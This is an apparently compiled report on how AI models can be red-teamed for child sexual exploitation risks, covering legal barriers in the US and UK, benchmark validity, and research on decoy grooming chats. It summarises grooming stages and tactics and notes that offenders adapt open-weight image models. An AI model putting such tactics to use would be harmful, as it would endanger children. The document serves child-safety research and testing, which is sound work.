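# Testing how AI behaves in child exploitation scenarios that cannot lawfully or ethically be staged

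## Which behaviour needs testing and why it cannot be staged

Both children and adults who want to abuse them can use generative AI models to write text, hold conversations and produce images. Developers, regulators and independent researchers therefore want to know how a model behaves with each group. Much of their work is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. For most dangers, a tester can make the harmful request and examine the response. With child sexual exploitation, the most direct test would break the law or do harm. If a tester got an image model to fail, they would have produced an illegal depiction of child abuse, and to see how a chatbot treats a child in sexual danger, they would have to put a child in that danger.

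*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a policy statement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers and child protection organisations could not test models directly because British law made it a crime to create or possess such material in any context. Most companies relied instead on "indirect and imperfect methods". A 2026 power to authorise testers now qualifies the ban.

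### Four roles a model can play

The behaviour to test depends on the model's role. An adult offender may ask it for help to find, deceive or isolate a child. The model should refuse, whatever the pretext, and reveal nothing that would make the abuse easier. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a set of 500 test prompts, grades an answer by the practical help it contains, so a usable plan counts as a failure even when the user calls it fiction or research. But parents, teachers and police officers also ask how offenders operate, and a model that refuses them all withholds useful information from people who protect children. A test with only malicious requests cannot detect that fault.

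When a model is talking with a child, simply refusing is often the wrong response. A child who tells a chatbot about abuse needs an age-appropriate reply and encouragement to contact someone who can help, such as a parent, a teacher or a crisis line. The model should also keep sexual content out of the conversation and avoid making the child more emotionally reliant on it. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues therefore count it as a failure when a model doesn't direct a child to human support when it should.

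An image generator should not produce sexual depictions of children, whether from a written description or by altering a photograph. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, place part of this duty on developers, who they say should remove abuse material from the training data and prevent a model from combining things it learned separately from lawful pictures into something unlawful. Once users can download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer can no longer enforce a refusal. Testers therefore want to know whether the model is able to produce the material, as well as whether it refuses to.

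In the remaining role, the model reads other people's chats. A platform may use a model to look for signs of grooming, and researchers have trained software to do this on grooming chat logs, as in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (2025). Since nobody is asking the model to do wrong, good conduct here means accuracy, which involves catching dangerous conversations early enough to matter and leaving harmless ones alone. The difficulty for testers is finding realistic conversations to try it on.

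### What CSAM and grooming mean

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, video or other depictions of the sexual abuse of a child, including AI-generated ones where the law covers them. AI-generated CSAM includes both wholly synthetic pictures and altered photographs of real children. Greijer and Doek (2025) prefer the term CSAM to "child pornography", which can suggest that the child consented. A working group of UN agencies, police bodies and charities approved their *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation*.

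In grooming, an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse the child. It differs from solicitation, which is an unwanted sexual remark or request. *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* (2023) notes that solicitation can be a single brief contact, whereas grooming involves building a relationship. A single test prompt can therefore represent a solicitation but hardly a relationship.

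The best-supported account of the stages comes from research on abuse in person. Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic (2021), in *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming*, set out five:

1. The offender selects a victim, often a child with some emotional or family vulnerability.
2. The offender gains access to the child and isolates the child from others.
3. The offender builds trust, sometimes with parents and institutions too.
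4. The offender gradually accustoms the child to sexual content and physical contact.
5. After the abuse, the offender works to keep the child silent or to continue.

The same three researchers had tested this model in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*. They collected 77 behaviours from the literature, asked 18 experts how relevant each was to grooming, and kept 42 based on the ratings. This is evidence that specialists recognise the model, but it does not show how often real offenders follow it.

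A test that follows only the slow, staged pattern of grooming will miss some of what offenders do online. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* summarises an older scheme by the researcher O'Connell, in which the offender forms a friendship, deepens it, checks whether adults are supervising the child, creates a sense of exclusivity, introduces sexual topics and finally tries to meet, though the order can vary. Kaya and Erdem (2026), in *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, report a broadly similar sequence but a faster pace. Their review, which covers only 13 records, cites an analysis of real conversations in which some offenders skipped the trust-building and turned to sex at once. Greijer and Doek state that slow grooming is not the most frequent form of online exploitation, but they rely on a British police assessment from 2013, and the share of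 quick approaches today is uncertain.

The early stages of grooming also contain little that anyone would prohibit. Winters and colleagues give the examples of buying a child presents and playing games, which caring adults often do. A tester can therefore lawfully try out the opening of a grooming process without going near its end, but grading is harder. Winters and colleagues also describe a hindsight bias in which people who know that abuse took place overestimate how well they could have predicted it. A grader who knows that a conversation came from an offender may find warning signs in it that a model without that knowledge could not fairly be expected to detect.

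### The reasons against staging

The most obvious obstacle is that testers may commit a crime by producing the material. This is clearest for images. The law on written material varies, which Greijer and Doek trace to differences between treaties. A UN protocol on the sale of children covers "any representation, by whatever means", which includes writing and sound. Two Council of Europe conventions and the 2011 EU directive cover only visual depictions, while the newer UN cybercrime convention requires states to cover visual material and lets them add text and audio.

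Carefully planned tests can still produce illegal content. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from the industry alliance Tech Coalition, warns that this can happen even when testers are not looking for such content, and advises companies to settle their reporting procedures beforehand.

Keeping a synthetic picture in a locked laboratory avoids some of the harm it could do, but not all of it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list seven kinds of harm from AI-generated CSAM, and several of them, such as the growth of a commercial market, depend on people circulating or seeking out the pictures. But a model can produce the likeness of an identifiable child, including a child whose abuse was photographed years ago, and pictures can leak from a laboratory. Containment is therefore an argument for testing under strict control by a few people, not for leaving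 each developer to decide for itself.

Another reason not to stage these tests is that they could harm the children who took part. The direct way to learn how a chatbot responds to a child in a sexual or manipulative conversation is to let a child have that conversation. The worse the model behaved, the more the result would matter, but the more the child would suffer. Text alone could cause serious harm. According to Greijer and Doek, victims of grooming often suffer the same consequences as victims of physical sexual abuse.

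Consent cannot make such a study ethical either. In a medical trial, adults may accept a known risk, and their informed consent is a large part of what makes the trial ethical. But ECPAT, an international network against child sexual exploitation, states in its *Overview of Terms and Recommendations* (2025) that children "can never consent to their own exploitation or abuse", even when they have reached the legal age for sexual activity. ECPAT is giving advice on vocabulary there, not on research ethics, but the principle also applies to research. Parents cannot consent on a child's behalf, because they have no right to agree to the child's exploitation. Informed consent would also distort the results, because a child who properly understood what the chatbot might do would be on guard and would no longer behave like an ordinary user.

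Finally, people who write the prompts, read the answers or view the images are repeatedly exposed to disturbing material. AISI includes researchers' wellbeing among the things that safeguards for newly permitted testing must protect. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues told their researchers in advance what kinds of content to expect and let them opt out at any time. These precautions are sensible, but how much harm testers suffer and how far such precautions reduce it remain open questions.

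The reasons weigh differently on different kinds of test:

| Reason | Written prompts and answers | Images and video | Live conversation with a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output may be a crime | Depends on the country and the content | Yes in most countries, often even if no real child appears | Depends on what the conversation produces |
| A real child is at risk | No, if the text concerns invented people | Yes, if the output shows or resembles a real child | Yes |
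| A child cannot consent | Does not arise, since no child takes part | Arises for any real child depicted | Yes |
| Testers may suffer harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, for those who supervise or read the transcript |

Testers have the most freedom with text. With images, the main obstacle is legal, and a legislature can remove it for chosen testers. Exposing a child to a chatbot that may exploit them would be unacceptable whatever the law said, so testers can only study this by replacing the child with an adult, a program or a record of past events.

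### Four questions to put to any substitute

Every replacement creates a validity gap, a difference between what the test measures and the real behaviour it is meant to assess. Four questions help to judge how large the gap is.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a test's score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues report a failure rate, the share of test cases in which the response is unacceptable. This is only partial evidence of how dangerous a model is to children because, as they acknowledge, it captures how often a model fails but not how badly. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in the harm they enable.

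A label such as "child safety" on a test is weak evidence of what its score means. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 standard tests, 39 of them about safety. Safety tests that supposedly measured the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. The ranking on one popular test of social bias was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

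External validity concerns whether a test result carries over to real use, or, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) frames it, to whom and where a finding applies. A model may refuse a tester's single blunt request but give way to an offender who spreads the same request over three weeks of friendly conversation. The most convincing check is what *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive validity, which is whether the score forecasts performance once the system is in use. Testers can seldom make that check here because real conversations are private and their outcomes often stay hidden. Realistic tests are rare even where no such barrier exists. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

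Is the grading accurate? Sensible people disagree about borderline answers. When a second parent re-graded a sample of responses for Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, the two parents agreed on 78% of them. That sounds high until one allows for luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score equals 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.525, which implies that graders would have agreed on about 54% of the responses by chance alone. Large tests usually use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's responses. If developers tune the judge to match human verdicts, its verdicts on borderline cases can be no more certain than the human ones.

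Test results have to be read against the number of attempts. The Tech Coalition points out that the meaning of 500 harmful outputs depends on whether they came from 1,000 attempts (a failure rate of 50%) or 10 million (0.005%). Even if a model fails in none of 300 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the rule of thumb, for 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of attempts). On a service that handles a million such conversations, that would allow 10,000 failures. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Counts from expert red teamers working by hand need to be read differently, because red teamers look for new weaknesses, and the number they find reflects their skill and persistence as much as the model's everyday behaviour.

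## What the law allows a tester to do

The United States and the United Kingdom both outlaw most AI-generated CSAM. US federal law has no exemption for testers, but the UK Parliament has given a minister the power to create one.

### US federal law

The main definition is in section 2256(8) of Title 18 of the US Code, which contains most federal crimes. It still uses the older term "child pornography", meaning a visual depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. It covers:

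- a picture whose production involved a real minor
- a computer-generated picture that viewers could not distinguish from one of a real minor
- a picture that someone created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part.

Other sections make it a crime to produce, distribute or possess such pictures. Image models can produce the likeness of a real child even when the prompt names nobody, so a tester cannot be sure of avoiding the last category.

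Congress passed Section 1466A in 2003, after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on computer-generated images. The section covers any kind of obscene visual depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the minor exists. US courts treat a work as obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it presents sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if as a whole it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The argument that a picture from a safety test has scientific value looks weak, because the value must lie in the picture itself rather than in the reason a tester requested it.

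Neither provision makes an exception for research. The closest is a narrow defence for a person who possessed fewer than three illegal pictures, showed them to nobody but the police, and promptly destroyed or reported them. It could help an employee who comes across a single illegal picture by accident, but not a team that needs hundreds of attempts to estimate a failure rate. The defence does not apply to producing such pictures.

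Text carries less legal risk than images. Both provisions cover only visual depictions, so they do not apply to a chatbot's practical advice to a would-be abuser. But the legal test for obscenity covers works that describe sexual conduct as well as those that show it, so a tester could still be prosecuted under more general obscenity laws over a sexually explicit story about a child.

Section 2258A also requires an online service provider that learns of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, requires companies to preserve the material they report for a year, according to Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Reporting a picture does not excuse the person who produced it, so a company whose own test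 goes wrong may have to send the authorities evidence against itself. The report should make clear that the picture came from a test, because investigators may otherwise spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist.

These rules slow down even specialists. Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, told Mithani that when one of its models performs badly, its engineers must wait for feedback from partners who have permission to store and review CSAM. One of its senior engineers said Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised to follow a set of Thorn principles that includes red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, although federal law forbids the most direct form of that testing.

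### The Anderegg ruling

In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the government cannot punish some private possession of AI-generated sexual images of children. The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated abuse images to a minor's account. Investigators linked the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors allege that he used Stable Diffusion, an image model that people can run on their own computers, to make hundreds of sexual pictures of young children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the pictures, and with sending them to a child under sixteen. The government accepted that the pictures showed no real child.

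The trial court dismissed the possession charge but not the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, wrote that Supreme Court precedent required this result, although the judges had "some concerns" about where those precedents draw the line.

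In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for abuse images of real children, because a state may try to protect the victims by destroying the market. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the court struck down a ban that covered computer-generated images even if they involved no real child and were not obscene. Anderegg's alleged pictures were obscene but showed no real child, so the appeals court had to decide whether *Stanley* protected possessing them at home or whether the *Osborne* exception applied.

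The government argued that synthetic images should be treated like real abuse images. It said that offenders could use them to groom children, that they might make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a real picture is real. Lee found that the Supreme Court had considered and rejected all of these arguments in 2002. The Court had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse, but the government offered no new evidence of one. The judges also read the research themselves, though they said not exhaustively, and found it inconclusive.

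This protection may not last. In a separate opinion, Lee and one of the other two judges said that lower courts would benefit from new guidance, since the technology can now do what some Supreme Court justices had feared in 2002. The legal commentator Calvert also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026).

Even if the right to keep obscene material at home does apply, it is of little use to a company's testers. It covers possession at home, but they work in offices and on company servers. It does not cover production, and a test of an image model produces pictures. Sending the results to a colleague for grading could count as distribution. Lee also noted that the right does not extend to having someone supply the material or to transporting it across state lines, and a tester who prompts a model on a distant server may well be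 doing something like that.

The ruling also depends on the pictures not involving a real child. The government conceded this in Anderegg's case after seizing his devices. A testing team would have to be confident of it for every picture, including any that a model had based on a photograph or on faces in its training data. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered pictures of real children "implicate the interests of real children", and it left the ban on them in place. A company lawyer could not responsibly approve a test by relying on *Anderegg*.

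### The UK's technology testing defence

Before the Crime and Policing Act 2026, UK law made it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI-generated CSAM, but not to own a model built to produce it. A government factsheet of May 2026, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, explains that offenders take ordinary models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm DWF (2026). It creates an offence aimed at these models and allows the government to protect testers.

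The image-generator offence in section 72 of the Act applies to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a thing for creating child sexual abuse images. The "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The factsheet says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers, since it is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. But an outside researcher who downloaded one of these models to test what it could do would possess an image generator. The section provides defences for the intelligence agencies, for the communications regulator Ofcom, and for anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A researcher might be able to use the last defence, but would have to prove it after being charged. As of August 2026, the official text of the Act listed the offence as not yet in force.

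The technology testing defence is meant to give testers certainty in advance. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences. The testing must aim to find out either whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether a technology can be used to create it. The first purpose suits a model that police or a charity have found circulating among offenders, and the second suits an ordinary commercial model.

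The government's earlier clause, described in a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, covered only tests for investigating child sexual abuse image generators, carried out by the minister or by people named in regulations. The final version covers more offences and lets the minister authorise testers directly, which should make it quicker to add one. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the wider power would extend to models that give advice on grooming techniques. It does so by including the existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual", which is any item containing advice on how to abuse children sexually and could include a chatbot's written answer.

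The table gives the listed offences that matter most for child safety testing in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists. All three lists also include extreme pornography offences, and those for England and Wales and for Scotland include intimate image offences.

| Offence the defence can cover | What it would let an authorised tester do |
|---|---|
| Making, sharing or possessing indecent photographs of children, including realistic computer-generated ones | Ask an image model for prohibited pictures, keep the results and pass them to colleagues for grading |
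| Possessing prohibited images of children, such as drawings | Run the same test for pictures that are not realistic |
| Making or possessing an image generator | Obtain and run a model that an offender has adapted |
| Possessing a paedophile manual | Ask a chatbot for help with abuse and keep its answers |
| Sending indecent messages over a public network | Test a model that runs on somebody else's servers |

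The list does not include the offences of communicating sexually with a child or meeting a child after grooming, so the minister could not use this defence, as it stands, to protect a tester who put a real child into a sexual conversation with a chatbot. That is plainly right, but it means the Act makes direct testing possible only for cases in which an adult misuses a model.

The Act does not specify who may be authorised, so a developer, charity, university or regulator could qualify. It also leaves the conditions to the regulations and the minister, who may vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to recover costs, and make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The Act itself does not require secure storage, a date for deleting the pictures, support for staff or publication of the results. These details will decide how safe the testing is and how much outsiders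 learn from it. Developers who could test in private and publish nothing might make their models safer, but parents and rival researchers would have to trust that the models had improved.

Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only grants a power to make regulations and does not itself protect testers. A tester is protected only if those regulations are in place and the tester has a personal or corporate authorisation under them. Without both, asking a model for prohibited pictures in the UK carries the same risk of prosecution as before the Act.

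A British authorisation would not change the law in other countries. If a company's London office ran an authorised test and sent the pictures to engineers in California, the authorisation would not protect the engineers under US law. International developers would need to keep the pictures in the UK and send only scores and written findings abroad.

Most companies therefore still have to work with lawful substitutes. The Tech Coalition advises them to imitate how offenders behave, in several languages and with changing tactics, while staying within the law. This is easier with text than with images, because a realistic request for an image may produce an illegal one.

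### Should the US create a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, is the most prominent advocate of one for CSAM testing in the United States. She told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". She argues that offenders can try anything on a model while testers must stop short, so a company that sincerely wants a safer product takes a legal risk by checking it.

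The case for letting a company's staff produce illegal pictures in tests depends on how much necessary information lawful tests would miss. There is little evidence on this, partly because nobody without legal protection can run the direct test and compare the results.

Pfefferkorn would prefer a short, tightly drawn statute. There are quicker routes, but each is weaker:

- The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute responsible testers. It adopted a policy of this kind for good-faith security research in 2022. A later administration could withdraw it.
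- The president could issue an executive order, with the same drawback. President Trump revoked his predecessor's orders on AI within days of taking office.
- Companies could reach private agreements with the Justice Department one at a time, which would be slow and would favour firms with large legal teams.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI developers protect outside researchers who break terms of service in good faith. A developer can agree not to sue researchers or close their accounts, but it cannot stop a federal prosecutor from bringing a criminal case.

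Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM includes an exception for adversarial testing, but Mithani points out that such state exceptions give no protection from stricter federal laws. A company testing in Arkansas could therefore comply with state law and still commit a federal crime.

The most serious objection to a safe harbour is that offenders might use it. Somebody caught with AI-generated CSAM could claim to be a safety researcher, and prosecutors might then have to disprove it. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That would defeat most false claims, since a defendant would need to show a contract. But it would also exclude academics and charities unless the company invited them, so developers would choose who tests their models. The British system handles this better because a minister decides who may test before testing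 starts. An offender therefore cannot invent the excuse afterwards, and an independent body can apply without the developer's permission. It adds bureaucracy, though, and may delay testing while new models keep appearing.

Mithani reports Pfefferkorn's impression that some in Washington see legal protection for red teaming as a favour to large technology companies, which they would rather punish. This opposition in Congress has little to do with false testers. It seems a mistaken reason to reject protection altogether, because children would benefit from a safer model whoever owns it, but it is a fair reason to keep the protection narrow. The law could grant immunity for producing pictures in a controlled test without excusing a company that releases a dangerous product.

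A safe harbour would remove one reason not to test, but companies may have others. Pfefferkorn renewed her call to change the law in *The New York Times* in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualised images of children. The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, agreed that the law should change but was not convinced that xAI wanted a much safer model.

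Some child safety campaigners want testing to be compulsory. Section 111 of the British Act offers a defence to people who choose to test, but it requires no one to do so. A duty would cover companies that are reluctant to test, but the government could hardly require direct testing before making it legal. A duty would also lead many more organisations to hold illegal pictures, including some with poor security. A sensible compromise would be to require developers to submit their models to a small number of authorised testers, so that every major model is tested directly without every developer having to run the tests.

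Congress had not created a safe harbour when Pfefferkorn wrote in January 2026. According to the news site Newser, she asked Congress to hold immediate hearings and begin work on one. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill about screening training data for abuse material, would not give a defence to someone who makes a finished model produce such material.

### What direct testing could add

A direct test would remove the need to guess how a model would respond to a prohibited request from how it responds to a harmless one. A model might refuse every lawful imitation of an abusive prompt and still comply with a real one, or the reverse. Hanson points out that developers who cannot test continuously cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. An authorised team could make the prohibited request, change the safeguard and make the request again.

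Authorisation could also settle a dispute about what models can combine. Thorn argues that a model that can depict both children and naked adults can produce sexual pictures of children. Researchers can currently examine this only by analogy, as in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), which uses children wearing glasses as a stand-in. With authorisation, a team could test the claim directly on a given model.

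The most valuable use of authorised direct testing may be to check whether harmless proxy tests work. Suppose an authorised team ran both a direct test and a proxy on twenty image models. If the models that failed one also tended to fail the other, developers could use the proxy with some confidence. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would know to stop using it. The team could publish the comparison without releasing any images, so testers in countries with no exemption would benefit too.

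Direct tests would still leave large gaps. Authorised testers may lack an offender's patience or knowledge of current tricks. They can establish that a failure is possible and how often it occurs with their own prompts, but not how many people are trying the same thing on the public service or how many succeed.

The largest gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A tester examines one version, but offenders can make others. Pfefferkorn, in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, notes that developers released early image models with few controls on training them with explicit content, and that people still use versions of those models. Prosecutors say that Anderegg added components to his copy of Stable Diffusion to extend what it could draw. The government's factsheet describes a single anonymous web page with links to adapted models that reproduced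 the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. An authorised team could test those models once somebody had found them. Before a new model's release, the team could also try altering it in the ways that offenders are known to favour. But a good result for the original would not show that the model stays safe after someone else retrains it.

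## Decoy operations and how their transcripts differ from real victims' conversations

Most testers still need a lawful substitute for the child. One option is a decoy, an adult or a program that poses as a child. Police have used decoys since the early years of internet chat. Decoy transcripts show how real offenders groom without putting a real child at risk, but they differ from victims' conversations because decoys don't behave like children and offenders respond to the person they are talking to.

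### How the operations work and what they yielded

In a typical police operation, an officer poses online as a young teenager and waits for an adult to make contact. The officer keeps talking until the adult commits an offence, often by arranging to meet for sex, and police make the arrest at the meeting place. Sometimes an officer instead takes over a conversation an offender has started with a real child.

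Mitchell, Wolak and Finkelhor (2005), in *Police Posing as Juveniles Online to Catch Sex Offenders*, surveyed 2,574 US law enforcement agencies about arrests in the year from July 2000. They estimated that officers posing as minors made 644 arrests (335 to 953 within the margin of error), a quarter of all arrests for internet sex crimes against minors. Arrests from undercover operations of all kinds rose from 826 in 2000 to 3,137 in 2006, according to *Growth and change in undercover* (Mitchell, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2010). Mitchell, Wolak and colleagues (2012), in *Investigators using the Internet to apprehend sex offenders*, reported that officers posed as minors in 76% of undercover investigations in 2006.

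The best-known volunteer decoy group is Perverted-Justice, a US organisation that trained adults to pose as minors, passed evidence to the police and published the transcripts after a conviction. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) reports that the group's website held 502 chats by February 2010, and warns that nobody outside the group could check whether the transcripts were complete. The collection leaves out adults who grew suspicious and stopped replying, since they were never convicted.

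The children's charity Terre des Hommes used a different kind of decoy in 2013. "Sweetie" was a computer-generated ten-year-old Filipina girl operated by four researchers in Amsterdam, according to The Week's *Meet Sweetie*. Over ten weeks about 20,000 people approached her. WSHU (2013) reported that the charity identified 999 men and one woman from 71 countries, including 254 people from the United States, 110 from the United Kingdom and 103 from India. Researchers traced them through personal details they had volunteered in the chat, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Sweetie' sting nabs 1,000 alleged online child abusers*, and gave their profiles to Interpol. These identifications were not convictions, and legal experts at the conference covered in Leiden University's *Virtual girl leads to arrest of online child abusers* (2016) concluded that whether such a chat is a crime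 depends on the country.

The Sweetie operation showed how much demand there was for live abuse by webcam, but its chats are a poor guide to grooming. The men the charity identified were offering to pay for sexual acts, so they had less reason to spend weeks winning a child's trust.

### From criminal evidence to research data

Researchers rarely get access to real victims' conversations, which police hold under strict conditions. The Perverted-Justice decoy logs were free and public, and each came from a case that ended in a conviction, so researchers knew which speaker was the offender. The review *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025) describes the logs as a key resource for analysing grooming tactics, but notes that they may not capture how offenders behave with real victims.

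Decoy chats became a standard test for software in 2012, when PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions, set a task on identifying sexual predators. Entrants received a collection of chats in which the offenders came from Perverted-Justice logs, and had to pick out the predators and the lines that best revealed their behaviour. The test data contained 155,128 conversations among more than 218,000 users, of whom 254 were predators, according to *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (2017).

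Simple accuracy means little with so few offenders. A program that never accused anybody would be right about 99.9% of users. The organisers therefore used a score that combines precision (the share of accused users who really are predators) with recall (the share of predators whom the program finds):

F = (1 + b²) × precision × recall / (b² × precision + recall)

The organisers set b to 0.5 for identifying predators, which penalises false accusations more than missed predators, and to 3 for identifying lines, which penalises missed lines more than wrongly flagged ones. A perfect program scores 1 on either measure.

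In PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), the best entry scored 0.93 at identifying predators, but the best score for finding the lines that revealed predatory behaviour was 0.48. The team that won the first part scored almost zero on the second. A program can therefore identify predators well without locating the behaviour that makes them dangerous, which a moderator would need to see.

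Even the 0.93 may overstate the winner's performance. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) points out that the organisers had not removed cues specific to each chat platform. The offenders' chats and the ordinary ones came from different sources, so a program could raise its score by recognising a chat's source.

Researchers still use decoy data. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers have evaluated much of the work in this field on the PAN collection, and that most detectors judge a conversation only after it has ended, when a warning comes too late. In *StagePilot*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a grooming simulator on Perverted-Justice decoy chats, so any peculiarity of the decoys may carry over into the simulated child and offender.

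### What changes when the child is real

Mitchell and colleagues compared 124 arrests from decoy operations with 129 arrests of offenders who had met a real child online. The decoy cases moved faster. Contact had lasted a month or less in 59% of them, compared with 30% of the cases with a real child, and only 10% involved more than 30 online interactions, compared with 51%. First contact took place in a sexually oriented chat room in 48% of decoy cases and 15% of the others. The figures are from 2000 and 2001, and the exact percentages have surely changed, but they give a reason to doubt that a sting follows the course of ordinary grooming.

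The closest comparison of the conversations themselves comes from Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*. They collected 60 chats with convicted offenders, 20 each from Perverted-Justice volunteers, undercover officers and real victims, and noted which of 14 grooming tactics appeared in each chat. Six tactics differed significantly between the groups:

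| Tactic present in the chat | Volunteer decoys | Police officers | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of the age difference | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| Questions about sexual history | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Testing what the child would agree to do | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| Discussion of phone calls | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| Personal compliments | 100% | 83% | 65% |
| Handing the child apparent control | 100% | 70% | 75% |

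Chat length may explain part of this pattern. The volunteers' chats averaged 1,425 lines, the victims' 523 and the officers' 257, so each tactic had far more chances to appear at least once in a volunteer's chat. Length cannot explain the first row, though, because the officers' chats were the shortest, yet the age difference came up far more often in them than in the victims' chats. That result is also among the strongest statistically, whereas the last row (p = 0.03) could easily be due to chance, given that 14 tactics were tested.

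The table also shows that transcripts from volunteer and police decoys differ. Ringenberg and colleagues had expected the two groups to be similar because both are trained adults. But officers gave vague answers to questions about sex and meetings, and offenders may have changed their approach in response. Some of the difference may come from incomplete records, since the police transcripts rarely covered the whole interaction and often ended when the pair moved to another app.

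*Deceptive Identity Performance* (Chiang and Grant, 2018) examined one British offender's conversations with 20 real victims, drawn from about 2,500 transcripts recovered by police. He used 17 false identities, and under most of them he raised sexual topics within the first 20 lines. In more than half of the transcripts, he used overt persuasion, such as commands and threats to end the conversation. He also blackmailed some of the girls, whose replies included bargaining, begging and expressions of fear.

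The same two linguists had found neither overt persuasion nor extortion in an earlier study of Perverted-Justice chats. Because one prolific blackmailer may be unusual, they and a colleague checked a much larger set of decoy chats. Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant (2018), in *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion*, searched 622 logs and found that overtly persuasive language was rare and extortion never occurred. This is strong evidence about the decoy logs but weaker evidence about how often offenders threaten real children, because the data on real victims in this comparison still come from one offender.

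Ringenberg and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in coercion between their three groups. The findings can be reconciled because Ringenberg's team counted a chat as coercive if the tactic appeared at all, and their category was broader than blackmail, so mild pressure on a decoy would count. Their sample was also small. With 20 chats in each group, a tactic could appear in 30% of one group and 55% of another without the difference being statistically significant. The safest reading is that decoy logs contain some pressure but almost none of the extreme kind.

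### Why decoys get different conversations

Decoys want evidence for a conviction, but an offender may only hint at what he wants, and a hint is hard to prosecute. Ringenberg and colleagues saw decoys repeatedly ask offenders what they meant, pretend not to understand innuendo and check whether a request for a photograph was sexual. Real victims rarely did this, and in their conversations the offenders did most of the prompting. Decoys also need proof that the adult knew he was talking to a minor, which explains why the age difference comes up so often in their transcripts. Decoys and offenders therefore say openly much of what is only implied in conversations with real children.

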